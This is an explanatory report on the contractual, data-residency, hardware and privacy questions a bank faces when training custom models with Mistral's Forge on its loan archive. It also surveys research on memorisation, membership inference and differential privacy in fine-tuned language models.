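The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, distinguishes between the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. The bank is the controller and Mistral is the processor, but Mistral acts as a controller in its own right in some cases, including when it trains its own models.

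Under the 12 March version of its terms, Mistral could train on a customer's personal data unless the customer had opted out or was using a product that Mistral opts out by default. Mistral changed the clause on 27 July. The exception now applies where "Customer is or has opted-out of training", according to ConductAtlas's comparison of the two texts (2026). The word "is" probably covers default opt-outs, but the clause no longer mentions them explicitly. ConductAtlas found the July terms still in force in September. Nothing suggests that Mistral trains on Forge customers' knowledge, which would be at odds with selling Forge as a way to keep that knowledge private. The bank should still get a sentence in its contract that rules out such training on Forge data, including checkpoints.

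If users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in a Mistral app, the company may use the feedback, together with the question and the answer, to train its models. Post-training depends on this sort of judgement, but credit officers comparing draft assessments should record their preferences some other way, because clicking those buttons could give Mistral the drafts and the applications behind them.

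The addendum also describes the data Mistral expects to receive. It lists "None" under "special categories", the GDPR's term for sensitive information such as health data. That would be wrong for the loan files, where an officer may have noted that a borrower fell behind during an illness. The bank would have to remove such notes before uploading the files or get the description changed.

Mistral may keep personal data for the whole duration of the agreement. A three-week training run under a three-year contract could leave loan files on Mistral's disks for three years, unless the bank deletes them or tells Mistral to. After the contract ends, Mistral must delete or return the data, and the customer loses access after 30 days. Mistral may still hold the data when access ends, and the addendum leaves the details of erasure to Mistral's own policies. The addendum also doesn't mention weights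 or checkpoints. Whether they count as personal data is a separate legal question, so the bank should name them in the deletion clause.

The bank has limited means of checking. It can ask for documents and, if those can't reasonably satisfy it, for one on-site audit a year. It must give 90 days' notice of an audit, so a short training run would be over before the auditor arrived. It must also agree on the auditor with Mistral and pay the whole cost. The contract has no fixed list of security measures to audit against, because the exhibit that should contain them refers to Mistral's Trust Center, a website that the company can update. Mistral promises that its updates won't materially weaken overall security.

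### Where the data may travel

In August 2026 Mistral introduced Regional Endpoints, web addresses that keep a customer's requests in Europe or the United States. Mistral said from the start that limited transfers to sub-processors may occur outside the chosen region.

Mistral AI's *Regional inference* sets out the terms of the service, which costs 10% more than the standard price. The European option uses data centres in the EU and the EFTA countries, which include Norway and Switzerland. Account settings, billing, access management and usage analytics may still pass through systems elsewhere. Mistral makes no commitment about location for requests sent to the ordinary global address.

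The guarantee covers only inference, not training, and the Files API, which customers used to upload data to the old fine-tuning service, isn't available on the regional addresses. The closest equivalent for training is the Compute page's description of GPUs "in Europe" for training and inference. That description is a fair indication of where the processors are, but it doesn't commit Mistral to keeping checkpoints, logs and support staff there. For Mistral's own clusters, even the location of the processors is unclear.

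Under the standard terms, customers authorise Mistral to send personal data to any country whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, and to other countries under legal safeguards such as the Commission's standard contract clauses. A bank that wants its training data to stay in the EU therefore has to add that restriction itself.

Customer data is most likely to leave Mistral through its sub-processors. Customers give Mistral general permission to appoint them, and Mistral remains liable for what they do. The current list is in Mistral's Trust Center. According to Mistral AI's *Who are your subprocessors, and how can I stay updated on changes?*, customers get emails about additions and removals if they subscribe by clicking a bell icon. They then have ten days to object, on reasonable data protection grounds. If the two sides can't agree, Mistral may end the contract or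 the affected service. A bank can therefore leave or be told to leave, but it can't veto a new sub-processor, which is a bad position to be in during a training run.

A sub-processor already on the list can also change where it works. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA and stops notifying*, found that Mistral had used Google Cloud for personal data only in Ireland until February 2025, when it added the United States. In the same revision, Mistral stopped promising to notify customers of "any changes" to the list and promised notice only when it added or replaced a company. Google was already on the list, so under the new wording Mistral wouldn't have had to tell anyone. The March 2026 addendum still ties its automatic emails to additions and replacements.

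Europe Alternatives' directory entry *Mistral AI* describes Google Cloud as Mistral's main inference provider. The entry is second-hand and may not reflect the move to Compute, and it doesn't establish that Google handles any Forge training. A bank needs a list of the sub-processors for its own training job, the country where each one works, and a right to be told if either changes.

### Checking the certificates

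A certificate can give a customer some assurance about things the customer can't inspect. The earlier Compute page claimed five certificates, but the current one names none. Mistral AI's help-centre answer *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification* confirms only one of those five and adds two others.

| Standard | Subject | Earlier Compute page | Help centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | Managing information security | Yes | Yes |
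| ISO 27701 | Managing privacy | No | Yes |
| SOC 2 Type II | An auditor's report on how controls worked over a period | No | Yes |
| ISO 9001 | Managing quality | Yes | No |
| ISO 14001 and 50001 | Managing environmental impact and energy use | Yes | No |
| ANSSI II-901 | French state rules for sensitive information systems | Yes | No |

The earlier claims may have been true despite the gaps. Data-centre owners often hold the quality, environment and energy certificates, and Mistral may have been listing its landlord's. These certificates have little bearing on the confidentiality of loan files.

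The II-901 claim matters more to a public body. II-901 is a government instruction on protecting sensitive systems, and it normally requires the organisation responsible for a system to approve that particular system. An agency should therefore ask which system was approved, who approved it, and when.

Mistral states in its help centre that it "complies" with ISO 27001, but doesn't name the sites or services covered. A certificate covering only its chat app and Paris office would give the bank no assurance about a GPU cluster in Bruyères-le-Châtel. The scope is listed on the certificate, and customers can request Mistral's compliance reports through the Trust Center.

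Mistral is also seeking SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for cloud services, but for a different product. *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle 100 % made in France* (Boero, 2026) reported in September that Mistral and the cloud company Numspot had begun the qualification process for a new managed AI service they offer together.

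## Training in the customer's own data centre

A bank that trains on its own GPUs avoids most of the contract questions about Mistral's disks, sub-processors and landlords, because its own administrators run the machines. But it has to get the hardware, install software it didn't write, and probably bring in people from Mistral who know how to use it. Mistral's promise on its product page of custom models "without infrastructure burden" therefore doesn't apply to a customer that owns the infrastructure.

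Mistral doesn't seem to have published an installation guide for Forge. Its contracts and sales pages cover parts of an on-premises project, and a customer has to infer the rest from how training clusters usually work.

### How many GPUs the bank needs

The amount of arithmetic decides how long a training run takes, and the amount of memory decides whether it can run at all.

Suppose the bank wants to continue the pre-training of a Mistral model on 100 billion tokens. Its own archive has about two billion, so most of the text would be financial, legal and general material, mixed in partly so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at 6 × active weights × tokens. For each token, every weight in use costs about two operations when the model reads the text (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the software works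 out the corrections. Mistral Small 4 uses 6 billion weights at a time:

6 × (6 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 3.6 × 10²¹ operations

An H100, an older Nvidia GPU that many data centres own, can do at most 989 trillion of these operations a second. Training jobs lose time moving data between chips, so assume 40% of the maximum, about 396 trillion. The run then takes 9.1 million GPU-seconds, or about 2,500 GPU-hours. Large 4, with 49 billion active weights, needs 2.9 × 10²² operations and about 20,600 GPU-hours. (The operation count also matters legally, since some duties under the EU AI Act depend on training compute.)

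The memory needed depends on the total number of weights, including those that a given token doesn't use. In full training, each weight takes about 16 bytes, of which 14 are also stored in a full checkpoint and two hold the current correction.

| | Mistral Small 4 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 119 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active weights | 6 billion | 49 billion |
| Operations for 100 billion tokens | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 2.9 × 10²² |
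| H100 time | 2,500 GPU-hours | 20,600 GPU-hours |
| Memory for full training | 1.9 TB | 16 TB |
| Fewest 80 GB GPUs for full training | 24 | 200 |
| Memory with a LoRA add-on | 0.26 TB | 2.2 TB |
| Fewest 80 GB GPUs with LoRA | 4 | 27 |

These figures are minimums because they leave out activations, the intermediate results the model computes as it reads. With 24 H100s, only about 16 GB in total would be left for them. GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so the bank would want at least four servers for Small 4. On those 32 GPUs, the run would take a little over three days.

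One server with eight H100s has too little memory for full training of Small 4, though it is fast enough. It could do the arithmetic for Small 4 in 13 days, and get through the bank's own two billion tokens in about six hours, but its GPUs have 640 GB of memory, a third of what full training needs. The gap between memory and computing needs is large in mixture-of-experts models like these, which hold all their weights in memory but compute with only about a twentieth of them for each token. Software can move some of the load into the server's ordinary memory, but training then slows down a lot.

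LoRA works on a much smaller cluster. The original weights stay fixed at two bytes each, and only the add-on's weights need 16 bytes each. The table assumes an add-on with 1% as many weights as the original model. Small 4 then fits in half a server, and the software skips about a third of the arithmetic because it doesn't compute corrections for the fixed weights. Mistral's *Your domain expertise. Your custom models. In your control* also lists QLoRA, which compresses the fixed weights, commonly to half a byte each. Small 4 and its add-on would then take about 79 GB, so two H100s might be enough. But the model may not learn as much from an archive through an add-on as it would through continued pre-training, and the add-on can harm other abilities, as it did at Thomson Reuters.

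Running Large 4 takes far less hardware than training it. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 GPUs. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the standard version runs on eight B300s. A B300 has 288 GB of memory, so full training would still need at least 56 of them. A bank could therefore buy one server to run Large 4 in-house but still have to rent machines to train it.

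### From installation to updates

Under Mistral's *Additional Terms for Use of Mistral AI Products on Customer Infrastructure* (2026), the customer alone is responsible for applying Mistral's recommended configuration and for fixing problems with its own machines. These terms took effect eight days after Forge's launch and cover Mistral's products in general without naming Forge. According to ConductAtlas's September copy of Mistral's main commercial terms, the recommendations come "as is", and each side's liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A bank would therefore probably bear the loss if a recommended setting wasted a month of computing.

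The software includes a scheduler that assigns jobs to servers, the training programs, and the interfaces that people and agents use to start runs. Poolside, another AI company, publishes instructions for installing its own models in *Install on-premises*, but they cover only inference on a single machine. Forge has to coordinate several machines, so Mistral's engineers would probably do much of the installation. According to Mistral's *Partnering with ambitious enterprises at the frontier*, the company sends customers project leads, application engineers, scientists, and deployment engineers, who look after uptime and security.

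An engineer who installs a cluster usually needs administrator rights. The installation doesn't require the bank's loan files, so the bank can revoke those rights before it puts any data on the cluster.

The base weights are the easiest part. Small 4 and Large 4 are open-weight models, so the bank's staff can download the files, check that nobody has altered them and copy them to the cluster without Mistral's help. Commercial models are harder to get. Mistral's *Deployment* lists them as available through cloud companies or Mistral Compute, while open-weight models can run on a customer's own hardware. Mistral does give some customers the weights of its confidential models, and it watermarks each copy so that it can trace a leak. Under Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), the watermark does not give Mistral access to the copy or the customer's data.

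Data preparation exposes the most data, because someone has to look at raw files to find out why the text comes out garbled. The bank's staff know what is in the archive and Mistral's people know how to turn it into training text, so the bank could give Mistral's people a few hundred invented or masked loan files to tune the tools on. The bank's staff would then run the tools on the real archive and check samples of the result.

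Many banks would first have to put their archives in order. Cloudera, which sells software for managing data, surveyed IT leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Of these, 89% said they knew where all their data was, but only 26% said it was fully governed (Tredger, 2026, *Cloudera partners frontier AI lab Mistral to bolster AI readiness*).

During training, a Mistral scientist would choose the mix of texts and the size of the corrections, then watch the penalty fall. For most of this work, the scientist needs only graphs, processor speeds and error messages. But when the penalty suddenly jumps, the cause may be a bad batch of text, and the quickest way to find out is to read it. During evaluation, the bank's credit officers can mark the drafts and pass on only the scores, but the scientist will then struggle to work out why the model keeps misjudging self-employed applicants.

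The final step is updating, which is more work for a customer with its own trained model. Mistral acknowledged that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and plans to tighten its safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen notes that organisations running the weights themselves get such improvements only by loading a new version. What the bank's model learned from the loans is in the old weights, so the bank would have to repeat the training on the new ones. A LoRA add-on fits the weights it was trained with, so it would also need retesting and probably retraining. The bank therefore has to keep the cleaned data, or be able to produce it again, for as long as it wants updates.

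To do all this without Mistral, a customer needs experienced staff. Mistral advertises more than ten AI labs that it has set up jointly with customers to make them independent in the long term. A bank that wants to keep outsiders away from its files should probably pay for this kind of staff training early on, even if its first model takes longer.

### Whether Mistral sees anything

Salamanca's promise that "we don't see anything of it" can be true of the loan files, since on-premises training doesn't require them to leave the building. But the bank has to arrange the project so that the promise holds, because Mistral's standard terms leave its staff several ways to see data or learn about the project.

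The most obvious way for information to leave the customer's data centre is through an embedded Mistral scientist. Salamanca described the service as optional, so a bank can refuse it, although one with no experienced staff would find that difficult. Mistral's terms for customers' machines contain nothing about embedded staff, including whose laptops they use, whether notes and samples may leave the building, or what happens to their user accounts afterwards. The bank should settle those points in its own contract. The scientist will still know which methods worked, and may next be assigned to a competitor.

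Remote support is a smaller risk. Mistral promises customers who buy through a cloud company or a reseller that it will not access their data unless they include it in a support request that reaches Mistral. The terms for customers' own machines contain neither this promise nor a description of how support works. A crash log can easily include the data that caused the crash, such as a payslip, so a bank should reproduce the fault with invented data before asking for help.

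Under those terms, Mistral creates "aggregated or anonymized" statistics from usage events, performance and billing figures and customers' feedback, and owns the results. The earlier version, in Mistral's *Additional Terms* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and didn't include this clause. The current text doesn't explain how the information gets from a customer's machines to Mistral. Software makers often collect it by telemetry, automatic reports that a program sends to its maker, but Mistral doesn't disclose whether Forge sends any. These statistics shouldn't identify a borrower, but they could reveal how often the bank trains and how large its jobs are. The bank can test whether Forge depends on telemetry by blocking the cluster's outgoing connections and checking that Forge still works.

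Licence checks may not need a connection either. Customers whose subscription has a limit, such as a number of users or servers, email Mistral a count every quarter. That suggests Mistral relies on customers' own figures for at least some products, though Forge could still have a built-in check.

Mistral can also verify the count by auditing the customer once a year during the contract and for a year afterwards, on ten business days' notice. It can do the audit itself or choose an outside auditor, and the customer must give access to its "premises and computer systems". The clause makes no exception for systems that hold confidential records. By comparison, a bank must give 90 days' notice to audit Mistral's handling of personal data.

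Of the written terms, this one fits worst with Salamanca's promise. Someone who visits to count licences may be able to open a loan file, though they have no need to. Customers who buy through resellers get better terms, including 30 business days' notice and an independent auditor with a duty of confidentiality. A bank that buys directly should ask for at least those terms, and for its own staff to operate the computers during the visit.

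The customer must still send Mistral a few reports. It must tell Mistral immediately about any suspected leak of Mistral's products or their weights. If it uses a base model that Mistral classes as carrying systemic risk under the EU AI Act, it must also report serious incidents within 48 hours and answer Mistral's reasonable questions about the risks. A bank writes these reports itself, so it can leave its own clients' details out of most of them.

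### Private cloud accounts and air-gapped sites

A bank without a suitable data centre can rent machines from a cloud company and install Forge on them. Mistral's services page calls this "your cloud, our stack". Mistral also advertises custom models as "trainable anywhere" and names public and private clouds. Salamanca's list of training locations left out those clouds, so the bank should get written confirmation that it can use them for Forge training as well as inference.

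The project then runs much as it would on-premises, except that the bank can rent 32 GPUs for a week instead of buying four servers. The cloud company's administrators control the hardware, as Mistral's would on Mistral Compute, so the bank would again need confidential computing to hide its files from them during training. When a customer gets Mistral's products through a cloud company, that company also handles all support, so crash logs go there first. Mistral lists Azure, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Snowflake, IBM watsonx and Outscale as routes to its models, and all but Outscale belong to American companies.

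An air-gapped site blocks most of the ways information could reach Mistral automatically. Telemetry can't leave the site, nobody can log in from outside, and any licence check has to work offline. The customer can email its quarterly count from another computer. All software and data enter on inspected drives, including the model weights, which take up 238 GB for Small 4 or about 2 TB for Large 4. Forge also can't call a model on Mistral's servers to write synthetic loan files or grade drafts, so the site needs a second model and the GPUs to run it.

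If the data centre is air-gapped, a scientist can't connect remotely and has to come in person. A defence agency would want that scientist to have security clearance, which might take months. The alternative is to copy logs out after a review, which slows down every repair.

Public evidence for training inside an air-gapped site is weak. Mistral's account of HTX describes Phoenix running on the agency's own machines, but that doesn't prove it was trained there. When Mistral announced its partnership with Cloudera in September 2026, it listed air-gapped sites under inference and promised only that training would run "within controlled environments". The mathematics of training doesn't require an internet connection, so training in an air-gapped site is probably possible, but a customer should ask to speak to someone who has done it.

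### The Cloudera partnership

Cloudera is an American company whose software helps large organisations store and process data in their own data centres or in the cloud. Its customers keep 30 exabytes (30 billion gigabytes) of data on its platform. Under the partnership, Mistral's models will run on that platform, and joint customers can have models trained on the data they store there. Abhas Ricky, Cloudera's chief business officer, gave "the loan decisions" as his first example of data that could make a model valuable.

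A bank that already keeps its loan archive with Cloudera could clean and select the files where they are, under its existing access rules, instead of first copying everything to a separate system. However, the announcement doesn't mention Forge or explain which company's software would run the training.

The partnership also brings in more outsiders. *Cloudera and Mistral connect open-weight models to data* (Gayton, 2026) reports that joint engineering teams help customers choose models and infrastructure. The bank would therefore have to restrict access for staff from two suppliers, one of which, Cloudera, is American.

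LeMagIT's *Mistral AI et Cloudera s'allient autour de l'IA privée* (2026) describes the alliance as mainly about private AI and calls for nuance in discussing sovereignty. That seems right, because keeping files on the bank's own machines helps keep them private but doesn't make the bank independent of its software suppliers. In late November Cloudera launched another product, Cloudera for Digital Sovereignty. According to Business Quarter's *Cloudera expands sovereign enterprise AI offering* (2026), it combines the existing platform with AI features and a wider network of European partners. The headline of LeMagIT's *Cloudera promet enfin une offre véritablement souveraine* (2026) says Cloudera is "finally" promising a truly sovereign offering, which suggests that its earlier ones fell short.

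### What Mistral charges for

Salamanca told VentureBeat that Mistral charges customers who train on their own GPUs a licence fee for the Forge platform but nothing for compute. Help with preparing data and the scientists are optional and cost extra. Mistral hasn't published a price for any of these. It also hasn't said whether the licence fee depends on the number of servers, users or something else, so a bank can't estimate how much a larger cluster would add to the fee.

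Avoiding the compute charge may not save much. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the example run would cost about $7,600 on Small 4 and $62,000 on Large 4. A real project needs many trial runs, and buying servers costs far more than renting them for a few days. Even so, for a bank that already has GPUs, the licence and the scientists' time could easily cost more than the compute. According to ConductAtlas, the main commercial terms also make all payments non-refundable.

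### Who owns the model, and what the bank keeps

Whether the bank can keep using its modified model after it stops paying Mistral depends first on the base model's licence. Small 4's Apache 2.0 licence is perpetual and irrevocable as long as the user complies with its conditions, so the bank could keep using a model built on it. Mistral Medium 3.5, another possible base, has open weights under a modified MIT licence, according to an excerpt from its model card on ConductAtlas, so a bank would need to read the modifications.

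Large 4 also comes under a modified MIT licence, with one exception that could affect a bank. According to Cornelißen, anyone may use the model, change it, train it further and pass it on, commercially or not. But a company needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use if it or an affiliate sells "model as a service", which means giving outsiders access to a hosted model whose inputs, settings or training data those outsiders largely control.

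A bank that uses Large 4 to draft credit assessments for its own officers isn't in that business. Its IT subsidiary might be, if it also hosts models for other banks. Under a strict reading, the exception would then also cover the bank's credit assessment model. But Cornelißen describes internal use as free in any case, so a bank with such a subsidiary should ask Mistral which reading applies.

The supply contract can restrict rights that a licence seems to grant. Under the terms for purchases through a cloud company or reseller, the customer owns its training data and the model's answers, but the definition of those answers excludes weights. Mistral owns its products and any modifications to them, except "Customer Owned Developments", which are what the customer makes to customise a product. When these terms end, the customer must stop using every customised model, and has seven days to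 destroy all copies and certify that it has done so.

A LoRA add-on probably counts as the customer's own development, but it doesn't work without the base model. Continued pre-training changes all the base model's weights, so the customer can't separate out its contribution and keep it.

The terms end automatically if the reseller's agreement with either the bank or Mistral ends. A bank could therefore lose its loan model, and have a week to delete it, because Mistral and the reseller ended their agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the sales pitch. Janiewicz told Gayton's outlet that companies need to own their models so that they can carry on "the day somebody decides to unplug them".

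The deletion rule may not apply to a model built on Small 4, because the Apache licence gives the bank separate rights. The bank can strengthen its position by downloading the base weights itself, keeping a record of the download, and having the contract state that a model trained from them belongs to the bank.

When customers buy directly from Mistral, the terms for using their own machines don't assign the trained weights to anyone or require their deletion when the contract ends, although Mistral can order the destruction of unauthorised copies after an audit. In the Cloudera announcement, Mistral promised customers "ownership over both the data and the resulting intelligence". The bank should have that promise written into the contract, with "intelligence" replaced by final weights, add-ons and checkpoints.

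Mistral can also change its terms during a contract. If a customer objects to a harmful change in the terms that cover use on its own machines, it can stay on the old version for up to twelve months. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral removed the equivalent right from its main commercial terms in September 2026, so for most kinds of change to those terms, a customer that objects can now only stop using the products before the change takes effect. A bank would want its contract to fix the version of the terms that applies until its project ends.

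If the contract ends on good terms and the base model was Small 4, the bank should be able to keep its data, test cases, checkpoints and finished model. It loses the right to use Forge and access to Mistral's training methods and staff. Before the licence runs out, the bank should export Forge's version records in a format other software can read.

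## What a trained model can reveal about its training data

A bank that trains a model on its own machines can keep every loan file in the building, but people elsewhere will use the finished model. Credit officers in other towns will read its drafts, and a foreign branch may want a copy of the weights. The drafts and the weights can both carry parts of the files out of the building, because training makes the model more likely to produce the text of those files. The model may learn general patterns, such as what a weak application looks like, or individual details, such as the €41,000 a particular borrower owes.

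Where a model is trained hardly affects what it can reveal about its training data, because the same files, software and settings would produce much the same model on Mistral's cluster as on the bank's own servers.

### How researchers measure memorisation

A model has memorised a text when it holds information about that text that general knowledge couldn't supply. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures this in bits. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store the text compressed. The amount memorised is the number of bits the trained model saves compared with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge. For example, a random 16-digit account number takes about 53 bits to store. If the trained model reduces that to 3, it has memorised about 50 bits.

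Researchers also estimated how much a model can hold by training small models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a LoRA add-on with 1% as many weights as Mistral Small 4 could hold about 0.5 GB. For a dataset of 200,000 loans, that is about 2.7 kilobytes per loan, which is more than enough for a name, an income and a debt. This is an upper limit, and nobody has shown that it holds for a model of that size, but limited storage capacity won't protect the borrowers' data.

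Extraction means getting a model to repeat its training text. Researchers usually give the model the start of real records and report the share that it continues with the true next words. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that extraction increases with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the training data, and the length of the prompt.

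A model can continue a text correctly by guessing, without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore argues for running the same test on similar text that the model never saw. In a study from a Munich hospital, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model with a billion weights correctly completed 3,402 names before it was fine-tuned on invented financial documents, and only 3,601 afterwards.

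Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can be damaging. If a bank trains a model on defaulted loans, anyone who can show that a neighbour's file was included has learned that the neighbour defaulted. The tester gives each record a score, typically based on how well the model predicts it, and counts records above some threshold as members. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. The AUC summarises the test's performance as the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

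Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to learn how a model's scores differ when a given record is or isn't in its training data. They then tested the attack on models of 10 million to a billion weights, trained on each text once, as is common in pre-training. The AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, stayed below 0.7. Training a 44-million-weight model with two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

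Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times, which makes membership much easier to detect. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) tested GPT-2, a small, old model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They identified 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, with an AUC of 0.98. That is good enough to check a suspicion about one person, but less useful for searching a whole town for borrowers. Among 10,000 residents, 100 of them borrowers, the test would flag about 66 borrowers and 99 other people.

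### What models gave away after training on private records

The nearest published match to the loan files is a Yale study, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025). Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 10,000 hospital records to suggest diagnoses. They left the patients' details in the records to see which ones the model would reproduce. Training raised the accuracy of the model's first suggestion from 48.6% to 54.8%.

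Li and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the opening of each training record and checked whether its output contained 30 consecutive tokens that matched the rest of the record. It did for 2.3% of records when the opening was 50 tokens long, and for 28.2% when it was 500. With 500 tokens, the original model's output also matched 7.2% of records, presumably because hospital notes are full of stock phrases. Across 10,000 responses, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 protected details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to staff, because the researchers' example is a doctor signing a report.

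Stopping the training early would have helped only a little. In a related medical model, memorisation had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy peaked at the seventh. Memorised text also remained after later training. In another medical model, up to 87% of the memorised passages were common to the versions before and after further fine-tuning.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how repetition in the training data affects what a model reveals. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four models with one to two billion weights, using between 1 and 50 copies of each. Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16% of the items that appeared 5 times, 64% of those that appeared 10 times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost nothing at 10 copies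 but 62% at 50. In a separate run that used the same 50 items at every number of copies, Gemma 2 2B revealed none after 1 copy and 98% after 50. A borrower's name could easily appear 50 times in one loan file, on every payslip and every page of the account statements.

The Munich team reached a different conclusion after fine-tuning models on 26,306 discharge summaries. Repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the models output a name. In the simplest test, the team's smallest Llama model revealed only one name.

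The difference may lie in what each team trained its models to produce. In Munich, the names appeared only in the model's input, while Noor and colleagues trained their models to output personal details. For the bank, continued pre-training is closer to what Noor and colleagues did, because the model learns to predict every token in the file, including the name. Supervised fine-tuning on pairs of applications and assessments resembles the Munich case, as long as the software penalises errors only in the assessments and the officers leave names out of them. If fine-tuning alone produces good enough drafts, the bank therefore has a privacy reason to skip continued pre-training on raw files.

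### Cleaning and rewriting the files

Removing duplicates takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that two language models correctly continued about 1% of passages that occurred once in their training data, and 45% to 48% of those that occurred ten times or more, though only 26 passages were repeated that often. But software that deletes identical pages won't protect a borrower whose name appears on fifty different pages.

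The bank could also strip out names, addresses and account numbers. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested this on 5,000 invented patient records. They added 100 more patients, each with a made-up drug name as the secret, and repeated some of these records up to 64 times. Removing identifiers protected the drug names hardly better than doing nothing, because drug names aren't identifiers and the filter left them in. The details left in a loan file could likewise reveal the borrower. If a port had only one failed fishing-boat loan, people there would know whose it was.

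Automatic filters also miss sensitive details. When Li and colleagues checked 200 of their model's outputs by hand, they found 30 identifying details that the detection tool had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as alcohol problems and family relationships.

Zhao and colleagues got the best balance of privacy and usefulness by telling a language model to rewrite each record and replace any rare detail with a plausible invention. This method gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy. GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, gave the best protection, so a bank that copied the method exactly would send its loan files to OpenAI. A small open model, which the bank could run itself, protected the secrets less well but left the trained model more capable. Replacing rare details is also risky in lending, because the rare detail may be the reason a loan failed.

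Another approach is to train a model on the real files, keep it private, and share only the synthetic files it writes. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 planted test messages repeated ten times each. They then trained a second model on 100,000 synthetic emails written by the first. The second model still showed traces of the planted messages, and the team could partly reconstruct some of them. But the synthetic emails revealed much less than the first model's weights did.

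The bank could train a small model in its own data centre, use it to generate synthetic loan files, and send only those files to Mistral Compute to train the large model. This would leak less than uploading the original files, but the bank shouldn't treat the synthetic ones as anonymous.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of training. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

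Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If both ε and δ are zero, no record affects the outcome, so the model learns nothing from the data.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain person's file was in the archive. Leaving δ aside, nothing they could do with the model would justify raising that estimate above 7% at ε = 2. The limit is 60% at ε = 5 and 97% at ε = 8, so the guarantee there is very weak.

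The usual method changes one step of training. The software calculates how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds the changes together, adds random noise, and updates the weights with the result. The size limit restricts how much any single example can affect the weights, and the noise hides the small effect that remains.

In practice, differential privacy works better than its formal limits suggest. At ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, even for details that appeared fifty times, and a smaller set of tests at ε = 8 also extracted nothing. However, a stronger test in Munich extracted some names from a differentially private model.

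Differential privacy makes models less accurate. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-weight model that Google trained from the start with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google found no memorised text in about a million samples, but judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-weight GPT-J on Wikipedia articles and checked the statements it then wrote. The table shows their results alongside those of Noor and colleagues, who tested how well Llama and Gemma 2 judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the Munich hospital's results for follow-up plans. All scores are out of 100.

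| Model | ε | Test | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 1B model, against Gemma 3 1B | 2 | Easy science questions | 71.3 | 51.8 |
| Google's 1B model, against Gemma 3 1B | 2 | Trivia | 39.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 5 | Sentence logic | 78.8 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 5 | Sentence logic | 86.5 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 6 | Similarity to real follow-up plans | 71.5 | 69.9 |
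| GPT-J 6B, fine-tuned | 8 | True statements on AI topics | 37.7 | 31.6 |

The losses range from under two points to more than thirty, so a bank can't predict its own loss without testing. None of these models is close in size to Small 4. The GPT-J result is the most worrying for credit assessments, because a model that had failed to learn a fact tended to write a false one instead of leaving it out.

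A bank also has to check what counts as one record. Google's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a 10,000-token loan file would fill about ten such sequences. By the standard rule for groups, ε for the whole file would be 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million. The bank would need to treat everything about one borrower as a single record and add enough noise to cover it. NIST, the US standards agency, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), to help buyers examine vendors' promises, such as a claim that software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database.

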